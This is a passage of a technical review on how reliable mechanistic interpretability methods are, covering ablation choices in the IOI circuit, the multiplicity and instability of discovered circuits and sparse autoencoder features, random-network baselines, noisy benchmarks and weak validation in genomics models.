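The IOI circuit's 87% faithfulness score depends on how researchers switch off (ablate) the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. They then rescored the circuit under different procedures.

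In the original study, Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating connections instead gave substantially higher scores. The version that best matches the original hypothesis ablates connections and uses the token positions that the circuit specifies. Its median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores were lower when Miller and colleagues ablated every token position, or replaced activations with values from another prompt instead of averages. Some procedures gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit favoured the wrong name.

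The result also depends on whether researchers average the score gaps before comparing the circuit with the full model, or compare the two on each prompt and then average the percentages. Suppose the full model has score gaps of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has gaps of 3 and 2. The average gap is 2.5 for both, so the circuit scores 100% by the first method. By the second, it scores 75% and 200% on the individual prompts, which average 137.5%. The original study used the first method, and switching to the second raised the circuit's score substantially. The scores on individual prompts also varied widely. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's gap was close to zero.

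Some of these choices correspond to different questions about the model. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so they knew exactly how it worked. At each position in a string, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters. Setting it to zero destroys that information, so the connection has to be in the circuit. But replacing its value with the one from another string changes nothing, because the positions are the same, so the connection can be left out.

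Both answers are right. Three automatic search methods recovered the expected circuit perfectly once they used the same ablation that defined it. In GPT-2 Small, averages over similar prompts also preserve the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to account for which name.

That defence doesn't cover the choice of whether to average before or after dividing, which is statistical and shouldn't change anyone's view of how GPT-2 Small works. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit made of connections by ablating connections, and reporting the worst case as well as the average.

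### How many explanations can pass

Even with a fixed test, more than one explanation may pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. When they explained each circuit's neurons as simple logical operations, such as AND and OR, they found an average of 535.8 consistent explanations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. When they started from two possible algorithms instead, 159 ways of matching one or the other to the network passed a causal patching test perfectly. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found through circuits rose from 38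 to 910,000.

The counts make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network might perform the same computation in two places. Their test for circuits also resembles faithfulness, which is less strict than the completeness test that Wang and colleagues proposed. If a network has two identical circuits and needs only one, each is perfectly faithful but incomplete. Duplication can't explain the patching result, though, because two different algorithms passed the patching test in the same network.

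Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, which gives some reason to hope that large models are more constrained. But the final layers of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues suggest that whether an explanation is unique may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model. They apply this to the dispute over DAS, since a direction can be useful for control even if the model doesn't normally use it.

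Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, three of the same researchers, then studied how much the results of a circuit search vary in real language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate that depends on which prompts were sampled, much as a poll result depends on who was asked. They used IOI and two other tasks, with GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. For each task they drew 100 new datasets by *bootstrapping* (sampling the original prompts with replacement) and repeated the whole search on each. They also drew fresh prompts, paraphrased prompts where the task allowed it, changed the strength of the ablation noise, and varied the method itself.

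The circuits changed markedly under nearly all of these variations. Testing every connection is slow, so popular search methods estimate each connection's effect with an attribution method, and errors in these estimates might have caused the changes. To check, Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effects for IOI in GPT-2 Small and found that these also varied greatly from prompt to prompt. Better estimates would therefore not be enough to stabilise the circuits. They recommend routinely bootstrapping and reporting how much the resulting circuits overlap.

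### The grid of 15,840 analyses

In August 2026, Mahale tested what happens when all these choices vary together. The method, a *multiverse analysis*, comes from psychology: a researcher runs every reasonable version of an analysis and reports all the results. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, applied it to IOI in GPT-2 Small, with options taken only from published implementations. These were the seven choices:

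- the objective used to search for a circuit (seven options, of which six worked);
- the type of ablation (seven);
- the source of the replacement values (four, for the five types of ablation that use one);
- the metric used to evaluate the circuit (four);
- the threshold that determines its size (three);
- the wording of the prompts (two);
- the seed, which selects the prompts (five).

Mahale planned 18,480 analyses. One search objective crashed every time because of an error in the library that Miller and colleagues had released, which left 15,840. Mahale had preregistered the plan, recording the methods and success criteria before the main run, and had drafted an abstract for either outcome.

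Mahale wrote a program that converts each circuit into a short statement like those a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. The main version of the statement gives the layers where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late) and the circuit's size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). The program produced statements for only 7,561 analyses, because no circuit met the threshold in the rest.

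The *flip rate* $F$ is the share of pairs of analyses that give different statements. If $N$ analyses produce statements of several kinds, and $n_c$ of them produce statement $c$, then

$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Suppose five of ten analyses produce one statement, three produce a second and two produce a third. Of the $10\times9=90$ ordered pairs of analyses, $5\times4+3\times2+2\times1=28$ agree, so the flip rate is $1-28/90$, or 0.689.

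In the real data, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", made up 41.1% of the results, and "late layers, sparse" made up another 28.5%. Mahale had proposed that evidence should count as fit to file only if at least 80% of reasonable analyses gave the same statement, and preferably 90% or 95%.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. About a third of the circuits had 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and over a quarter had 10,000. A tiny circuit might contain only the last steps of a large one, so "early layers, distributed" and "late layers, sparse" could both accurately describe what each search found. They contradict each other, as Mahale argues, if both are meant to describe the whole mechanism.

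Mahale therefore also calculated the flip rate under stricter conditions:

| Comparison | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All analyses | 73.2% |
| Analyses with the same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| All analyses, with size left out of the statement | 57.3% |
| Circuits of the same size | 27.5% |
| Circuits of the same size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

The 27.1% figure is the better estimate of how often analysts would disagree about *where* the mechanism is, and it is still above the 20% limit set in advance. It also averages very different cases. Every circuit with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, while the flip rate among smaller circuits ranged from 34% to 58% depending on size. Agreeing on one part of the method wouldn't remove the problem either, since fixing any single choice other than the metric left the overall rate above 70%.

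The circuits had little in common. The median overlap between pairs of circuits, measured as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either, was 4%. A large difference in size also keeps this figure low, even when one circuit contains the other. For example, a 10-connection circuit entirely inside a 10,000-connection one would have an overlap of only 0.1%.

Discovered circuits were more stable on average than random ones of equal size, with a flip rate of 27.5% against 42.3%, so the searches did find some structure. However, random circuits gave less stable statements only at sizes from 20 to 200 connections. From 500 to 2,000 they gave more stable ones, mainly because a large random selection touches almost every part of the model and always gets the same description.

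The study is also limited to one model and one task. The threshold excluded 52.3% of analyses, including 78% of those that used the *sufficiency* metric but only 0.3% of those that used *comprehensiveness*. As a result, comprehensiveness accounted for 52% of the remaining analyses instead of the planned 25%. The flip rate also depends on a program that the author designed to turn circuits into statements. Other size categories gave rates between 70% and 77%, so the result did not depend heavily on those cutoffs, but a program that described the roles of the heads might produce quite different results. Mahale has preregistered a smaller replication on Pythia 160M.

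### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Low overlap between the circuits would matter less if they all did the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found an example in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models' task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as "A B C D … A B C", with "D". The researchers built five sets of prompts, four from tokens grouped by frequency, from rare to common, and one from a mix. They ran three searches for each set in each model, which produced 75 circuits.

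The circuits differed between rare and common tokens, and those for rare tokens were larger, but the evidence suggests that the model does not copy rare words by a separate mechanism. Connections found only with one group of tokens also helped with the others. The connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Internal values from runs on rare and common tokens were interchangeable. Repeated searches on the same group of tokens also gave different circuits, so each search seems to have found one of several routes that work equally well.

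A positive control makes this result more convincing. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that six of them used different components for each rule. The tests used on the Pythia models detected this difference. In the Pythia models, they could still have missed a specialisation that changed accuracy by less than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, or one among the features inside a component.

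They also found that keeping all of a selected component's outgoing connections, instead of only the selected ones, could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. On IOI, however, Miller and colleagues had found that testing at the level of connections gave higher scores, so there is no simple way to convert one kind of score into the other.

To address the objection that the IOI circuits might also be interchangeable, Mahale compared which prompts each circuit in a pair got right. The paired circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015, so the circuits were not interchangeable.

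This doesn't establish that GPT-2 Small has many mechanisms for the task. The smallest circuits got about 51% of prompts right. If "right" means scoring the correct name above the other, that is close to chance, and there is little reason to expect circuits that can't do the task to agree. The largest circuits got about 95% right, so their kappa depends on a few mistakes. Comparing moderately sized circuits that all do the task well, using the transfer tests from the Pythia study, would be more informative.

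Sometimes different circuits do reflect different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one variant of a task often fail on another. For some pairs of variants, each circuit failed on the other variant, though this didn't happen with arithmetic. Researchers therefore need to test each circuit on the other's prompts before deciding whether a difference in structure matters.

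One proposed remedy is to keep only the connections that survive many repeated searches. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, randomly delete a large share of the prompts, search for a circuit, and repeat this many times. If a connection appears in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the circuits, they include it. If it is absent from more than $\tau$ of them, they exclude it. Otherwise they make no decision and leave it out of the final circuit. They prove that, with high confidence, the decisions to include or exclude won't change if someone adds, removes or replaces up to $r$ prompts, where

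$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

and $p$ is the probability of deleting each prompt. For example, with $\tau=0.9$ and $p=0.9$, the guarantee covers any four changes. With $p=0.5$, it covers none. A strong guarantee therefore requires searches that each use only a small part of the data.

Certified circuits for GPT-2 Small's language tasks, including IOI, had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary circuits and were at least as accurate. Certification addresses part of the instability that Méloux and colleagues found under resampling, but its guarantee covers only changes to the prompts, not changes to the ablation, metric or search method. In Mahale's grid, fixing the seed that selected the prompts lowered the flip rate by 0.1 percentage points, while fixing the metric lowered it by 13.8.

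## Sparse autoencoders tested against other seeds and untrained networks

Circuits built from neurons and attention heads use whatever parts training happened to produce. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to find better parts. An SAE has an encoder, which converts a model's internal values $h$ into latent strengths $z$, and a decoder, which rebuilds an approximation $\hat h$ from them:

$$z=\sigma(W_{enc}h+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat h=W_{dec}z+b_{dec}$$

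The function $\sigma$ sets weak or negative strengths to zero. Each latent also has a decoder vector, the direction it adds to $\hat h$ when active. In the standard design, training minimizes the reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty $\lambda\sum_i|z_i|$. A newer design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest latents for each token. Neither objective rewards a latent for matching a human concept or for being something the model uses.

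Researchers hoped that such latents would emerge anyway. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported readable latents in a small transformer, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. They suggested that a large enough dictionary might recover the model's "true features". In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) recount in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that Templeton's team found latents for individual chemical elements in a large SAE that were missing from a smaller one.

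### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

A method can produce interpretable results even when there is nothing to interpret. In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal predicted the emotional content. A scan covers thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tested each one separately. If 10,000 volumes each have a 5% chance of a false positive, there will be about 500 false positives. Correcting for the number of tests removes the effect.

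Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, ran a version of the salmon experiment on BERT. They gave the model random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for internal values that tracked whether each review was positive. Some values correlated with sentiment at the usual significance level, and a probe predicted it better than chance. They expect the correlations to disappear after correction for multiple comparisons, as in the salmon study. That correction doesn't address the probe's result, because the probe may be detecting real differences between words that survive random weights. A probe's score on a trained model should therefore be compared with its score on an untrained one.

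In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues made this comparison for saliency maps, the heat maps that attribution methods produce. They randomised the network's weights and found that the maps could still look plausible. For example, a map that mostly traces the outlines of objects will look sensible to a person whatever the network has learned.

### The same autoencoder trained twice

If SAEs recover a model's true features, two SAEs trained on the same model should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the seed that set their initial weights.

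Latents are numbered as arbitrarily as neurons, so the researchers first used an algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions nearly always score close to 0. The researchers counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner when they compared encoder vectors as when they compared decoder vectors, and scored at least 0.7 on both.

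On Pythia, 42% of the latents were shared between SAEs trained with different seeds. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Adding more seeds to the Pythia experiment increased the share of matched latents slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The unshared latents had worse labels on average, but some had good ones. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activations well. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to word fragments, often in foreign languages. Someone who had trained only the second SAE might have concluded that Pythia had no feature for these citations.

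The overlap rose with longer training and fell as the dictionary grew, and it was higher for SAEs trained with the standard penalty than for TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose report that earlier work on GPT-2, including *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), found over 90% of latents in common, but with smaller dictionaries and the standard penalty. The 30% figure therefore doesn't apply to SAEs in general, though the fall in overlap as dictionaries grow is discouraging for anyone hoping that larger ones would converge.

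In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a different seed. On average, a latent in one SAE reappeared in about 75% of the others. This doesn't contradict the 42% figure, because they compared only decoder vectors and used dictionaries half the size. More usefully, they found that most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

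Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents from the reconstruction worsened GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their lower activity. Of the labels for unstable latents, 38.9% mentioned substrings, compared with 11.3% for stable latents. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the labels alone.

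The unstable latents didn't reappear individually, but as a group they occupied much the same region of GPT-2's internal space in every run. A region can have many sets of axes, just as positions in a field can be described by north and east or by two diagonals. Training with different seeds seems to produce different axes for the same region. If so, the region is a property of GPT-2, but any single latent in it depends partly on the seed.

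### Larger dictionaries

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs of different sizes find the same features. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smallest SAE's reconstruction error rose by 0.59, twice the rise in the second smallest.

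To check whether such latents added information, the researchers inserted latents from the larger SAE into the smaller one, a method they call stitching. Latents with no counterpart in the smaller SAE mostly improved its reconstruction, so it had been missing information. Latents with a close counterpart mostly made the reconstruction worse, because the SAE then added the same information twice.

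A larger SAE can merge features as well as fill gaps, and its training objective encourages merging. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" as two directions at right angles, and both have strength 1 on a picture of a blue square. Two latents, one for each feature, add $2\lambda$ to the penalty, while a single "blue square" latent along the diagonal adds only $\sqrt2\,\lambda$, or about $1.41\lambda$, for the same reconstruction. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with room for nine combinations can therefore do better on the objective than one with the six basic features.

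Leask and colleagues found signs that SAE latents in GPT-2 can be broken down into simpler ones. They trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a first, and a latent for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with E. In a test of 1,000 latents, GPT-4o-mini read only the labels of a latent's parts and picked the latent's own label out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The parts explained only 55% of the variation in the decoder vectors, so the breakdown is incomplete. They conclude that no dictionary size is correct in general and that users should pick one to suit their task.

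### Transformers that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the test that the dead salmon suggests. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on several versions of the same models that had learned little or nothing:

- the model as it was before training began;
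- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread;
- the same, but keeping the trained embedding of each token.

As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so its input no longer preserved even the identity of each token.

A language model then labelled 100 latents from each SAE. To score each label, it used the label to judge whether the latent was active on the tokens marked in a passage. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Only the scores for the control with scrambled tokens were near chance.

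This result is less damaging to SAEs than it sounds. A random network still gives each token a consistent vector, so an SAE can easily find a latent for the word "the", and that latent will deserve a good label. Heap and colleagues measured how many tokens each latent responded to. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. The label scores did not capture this difference in what the SAEs had found.

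The overlap isn't universal either. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models got relatively low scores, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear gap between trained and random versions of a one-layer transformer. In another study, SAEs extracted much more structure from models trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues first called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but changed the title to fault the metrics, which fits their evidence better.

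### Dictionaries that can barely learn

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE rather than the model. They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They packed 3,200 random feature directions into 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE to recover them. When some features were much more common than others, as is likely in real models, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variation in the data, but TopK found 43% of the features and the other three found only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9%, so an SAE could recover them. The other three found almost none, yet still explained about 67% of the variation.

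They then trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B, each under one of three restrictions. The first kept the decoder vectors at their random starting values, and the second did the same for the encoder. The third, called "soft-frozen", let each decoder vector move but required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The table gives the share of variation explained for one SAE design and a fact-editing score for another. The editing test swaps latent strengths between, for example, Paris and Tokyo, and checks whether the model changes the country but not the language.

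| Version of the SAE | Variation explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Labels for soft-frozen latents predicted their activity with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for fully trained latents. When a probe had to recognise a concept from a single latent, even the SAE with a fully frozen decoder matched the trained SAE, with both scoring 0.70.

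The soft-frozen result is the most striking but also the easiest to overstate, because these dictionaries are partly trained. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a vector turn by about 37 degrees, so a vector that starts at right angles to a real feature can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, and the encoder is trained without restriction. Dictionaries with fully random parts did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, so those two tests do detect some learning. The experiment shows that an SAE can score well with decoder vectors far from where full training would put them. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the metrics, not a verdict on SAEs, and suggest that anyone proposing a new design should show that it beats these baselines by a wide margin.

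### Benchmarks that disagree with themselves

Researchers compare SAE designs with SAEBench, a standard set of tests. Chanin (2026), who had helped build SAEBench, audited six of its tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Two of them, *targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) and *spurious correlation removal* (SCR), did badly throughout. TPP removes the latents most relevant to one class, such as a profession, and checks that probes for the other classes still work. SCR trains a probe on biased data, for instance where all the doctors are men, then removes the latents linked to gender and measures how much of the bias goes away.

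Chanin first ran every test five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's own seed. TPP with 50 latents removed averaged 0.094, and two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful. Chanin then tracked scores during SAE training. With 500 latents removed, both TPP and SCR scores fell as training went on, so an untrained SAE would score best. On artificial data with known features, SCR at its usual setting ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

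The other four tests were better, but they were poor at distinguishing similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design from three seeds each and examined 34 scores. Only seven scores distinguished the variants convincingly, and four of those measured only reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best with each seed. A researcher who ran such a test with one seed could easily publish an improvement that was due to the seed.

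The most reliable test was a newer version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Korznikov and colleagues used the older version to test their frozen baselines, and report scores of 0.69 for a baseline and 0.72 for the fully trained SAE. Chanin estimates that, for an SAE on the same layer of the same model, the scores of two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 to be distinguished from noise. Averaging over seeds, as Korznikov and colleagues did for some results, lowers that threshold, but the older test may still have been too noisy to show an advantage for trained SAEs even if there was one.

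### The effect of a latent depends on where one looks

Labels and probes don't show that a latent affects the model, so researchers also ablate latents. A latent may be active on hundreds of tokens, and researchers usually measure the effect of ablating it at the token where it is most active. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that the measurement location then depends on the SAE. Suppose two SAEs both have a latent for weekdays, but one is most active on "Monday" in a news report and the other on "Friday" in a song lyric. If ablation changes the model's predictions more in the news report, the first latent will look more important, even if the two are otherwise identical.

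Noël tested this with six SAEs on each of two Gemma models. Noël started all six from the same initial weights, so that latent 12 in one corresponded to latent 12 in the others, and then changed one training choice in each. Any two SAEs picked the same token for only 13.9% of latents in one model and 11.3% in the other. Random picks among the first model's active tokens would have agreed 3.5% of the time. Google's published SAEs for Gemma agreed on 30–48% of matched latents.

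Under the usual method, 7.6% of the variation in measured effects in the first model seemed to come from differences between SAEs on particular latents. When Noël measured all six SAEs at the same tokens, this share became too small to detect. In the second model it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%, or to 6.3% with another reasonable way of choosing the shared tokens. Using more text made the problem worse because it added tokens on which the SAEs could differ.

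An earlier version of the paper concluded that causal importance isn't a property of a latent, because it varied so much between SAEs. Noël retracted that conclusion after finding that most of the variation came from the choice of token. The paper also reports that Noël withdrew five other claims during the project because they looked significant on 96 passages of text but not on 384. Few papers in this field record their failed results so openly, and these failures suggest that many small-sample findings elsewhere might not hold on larger samples.

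The way an effect is measured can also reverse a comparison with a null baseline. Noël compared the rarest latents in a trained SAE with equally rare ones in an SAE whose directions were tied to random values. Ablating the trained latents had 0.68 times as much raw effect as ablating the others, but 1.69 times as much when the effect was divided by the size of the change each ablation made. Both differences were statistically significant, and both measurements used the same latents.

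In the sections Noël checked, four of five published papers that ablate single latents didn't state which token they used, including the one by Bricken and colleagues. Templeton and colleagues used one hand-picked token. The controlled results are also limited, because both models are from the Gemma family, the SAEs were trained on only 12 million tokens, and the shared-token comparison covers only the 55% and 35% of latents that were active at a common token in all six SAEs.

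### Whether the latents are useful

Someone who only wants a tool may not care whether an SAE's latents are unique or even real, only whether it does a job better than the alternatives. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts that used types of jailbreak (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) absent from the training data. They had hoped that a probe built on a few readable latents would be less likely to learn accidental patterns and would work better on new jailbreaks. It did worse than an ordinary linear probe on the model's internal values, which also needed less computation. The team gave SAE research a lower priority as a result.

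Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE probes under difficult conditions, such as scarce data and wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage over ordinary baselines. Simple methods without SAEs were also about as good at exposing spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, which had at first seemed to be a strength of SAEs. In a post about the paper, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they call the results "substantially more negative" than the ones they had posted a few months before. The two studies aren't fully independent, as Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. Both also concern probing, where the researcher already knows what to look for and has labelled examples, whereas SAEs are attractive mainly because they need neither.

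*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* lists three tasks from 2024 where SAEs helped: finding and removing a bias in a classifier, spotting undesirable features in a model of human preferences, and stopping a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns used in programming) when labelled data were scarce. Each is a single example, and the baselines varied in quality. The first inspired the SCR test. Chanin's audit shows that SCR is a poor way to rank SAEs, but not that the original method failed to remove the bias.

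Several critics of SAEs still defend further work on them. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE as one useful way to divide up a model's internal space, and Leask and colleagues say much the same. Kantamneni and colleagues concede in their post that some future form of SAE may be useful even if current ones are not. The blogger agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, calls the loss of interest in SAEs an overcorrection.

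This defence works for some claims and not others. If a latent reliably flags harmful prompts on new data, it doesn't matter that another seed would have produced a different one. But failing to find a latent for, say, deception would be weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it, because many readable latents appear in one run and not in the next.

To address the instability, some researchers tie decoder vectors to points in the real data, and others put the latents in a fixed order so that the first few have to carry the most information. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many seeds, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed GPT-2's internal values almost as well as an ordinary SAE. More training data alone may not be enough, since *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*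 (2026) argues that SAEs can behave alike without learning the same features. Stability also doesn't prove that the model uses a latent, because an SAE trained on a random network might find a latent for "the" with every seed.

### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues think these failures have a common cause. Researchers treat explanations as observations, although every explanation, like a circuit, is an estimate that depends on the data and the method. They propose that a researcher should state three things before starting: the questions the explanation has to answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and how to measure errors. A question might be what the model would predict if a certain internal value were zero. The quality of an explanation $e$ is then its average error over the questions $q$:

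$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_q\big[D(\text{network's answer to }q,\ e\text{'s answer to }q)\big]$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two answers are. If exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest error, the task is identifiable. If several tie, the researcher should report all of them.

They distinguish four problems, and the SAE studies provide examples. Results may vary with the seed or sample, as Chanin's benchmark scores did. Every allowed explanation may fit badly. Several may fit equally well, which seems to be the case for SAEs from different seeds. Or the measurement may not match the claim, as when a researcher cites a good label score as evidence of something the model learned. More data helps with the first problem but not with choosing between explanations that fit equally well. For that, a researcher has to allow fewer kinds of explanation or run tests on the network that can distinguish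 between them.

Researchers test a result against alternatives by running the same analysis on randomised networks. If the result beats all $B$ of them, its p-value is $1/(B+1)$, the smallest possible, so 20 random networks are enough for $1/21$, or just under 0.05. Many such controls take little compute, but each SAE control needs its own training run. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours per SAE, so 20 controls would take ten days on one graphics processor. That is manageable for a company but would slow down a student.

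One objection is that researchers could still choose questions that favour their preferred explanation. Méloux and colleagues concede this and ask only that the choice be public, so that readers can treat it as an assumption. Another objection is that the failures come from particular methods and that better methods will fix them. Méloux and colleagues reply that most fixes so far, such as random baselines and simpler probes, are statistical remedies introduced one at a time. A third objection comes from researchers who believe that a network runs one particular algorithm. Méloux and colleagues don't dispute this, but point out that these researchers need identifiability more than anyone, because without it they can't tell from the evidence which algorithm the network runs.

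They exempt exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses. Browsing an SAE's latents for ideas needs no control group, but a claim that GPT-2 represents some concept with a particular latent needs both a control group and a second seed. Where the seeds disagree, a researcher could instead report a shared region like the one Gerasimov and colleagues found.

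## Genomics, weather and physics models

Biologists, climate scientists and physicists train neural networks on their own data, and often publish explanations of the networks in their own fields' journals. Many want to learn about nature as well as about the network, so they also need to show that what the network learned is true of nature. An explanation can describe a network correctly and still be wrong about biology, because the network may have learned a shortcut.

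### How genomics papers check their explanations

A genomic model might use a stretch of DNA, written in the letters A, C, G and T, to predict how active a nearby gene will be. An attribution method then scores each letter. If the high scores fall on a known *motif*, a short pattern that a particular protein binds to, researchers often conclude that the model has learned real biology.

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, surveyed how researchers check such results. They searched the Web of Science database for abstracts that combined terms for interpretability, genomics and machine learning, and found 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025:

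- 86% used only one interpretability method.
- Nearly half checked the explanations by eye.
- 2.81%, or about 100 papers, tested them with laboratory experiments.
- Most showed one to three successful examples, usually without saying whether others had failed.

The language model Gemini 3 Flash extracted this information from the full texts. The researchers gave it definitions and ten worked examples, then had it reread each paper and correct its first answers. One researcher checked 100 randomly chosen papers by hand and agreed with the model 98% of the time on average. In a similar survey, Moshkovitz and colleagues checked only 25 answers.

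The 86% figure is probably accurate for these papers, because the human's and the model's counts of methods matched in all 100. The 2.81% figure for laboratory tests is less certain, because their labels for the type of check differed in 4% of papers, a larger share than the figure itself. Still, laboratory tests seem to be roughly as rare in genomics as user studies are in XAI. The count of successful examples may also be unfair to some papers, because the model was instructed not to count statistics over many sequences as examples.

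### Five proteins and five methods

Zhou, Huang and Li then tested whether relying on one method and a few examples is risky. They trained three genomic models (DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3) to predict whether a protein binds to a given DNA sequence. They did this for five *transcription factors*, proteins that bind to DNA and help switch genes on or off. They excluded chromosome 9 from training and used it for testing.

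They explained the predictions with five methods:

- Integrated gradients, which Dai and colleagues used to score neurons, here scores the letters of DNA.
- DeepLIFT compares the model's internal values with those for a reference sequence.
- In silico mutagenesis changes one letter at a time and records how the prediction changes.
- LIME changes many letters at random and fits a simple model to the results.
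- The categorical Jacobian measures how a change at one position affects the model's predictions at the others.

The average rank correlation was below 0.4 for every pair of methods. It was highest for mutagenesis and LIME (0.37) and slightly negative for integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian (−0.02).

The methods disagree less than these figures suggest. Most letters probably matter little to a prediction, so two methods can rank them almost at random and still agree on the important ones. The researchers therefore also compared each method's top 20 letters, dividing the number on both lists by the number on at least one. The best pair scored 0.494, which corresponds to about 13 shared letters out of 20, although the researchers describe it as agreement on fewer than half of the positions. The other pairs agreed less.

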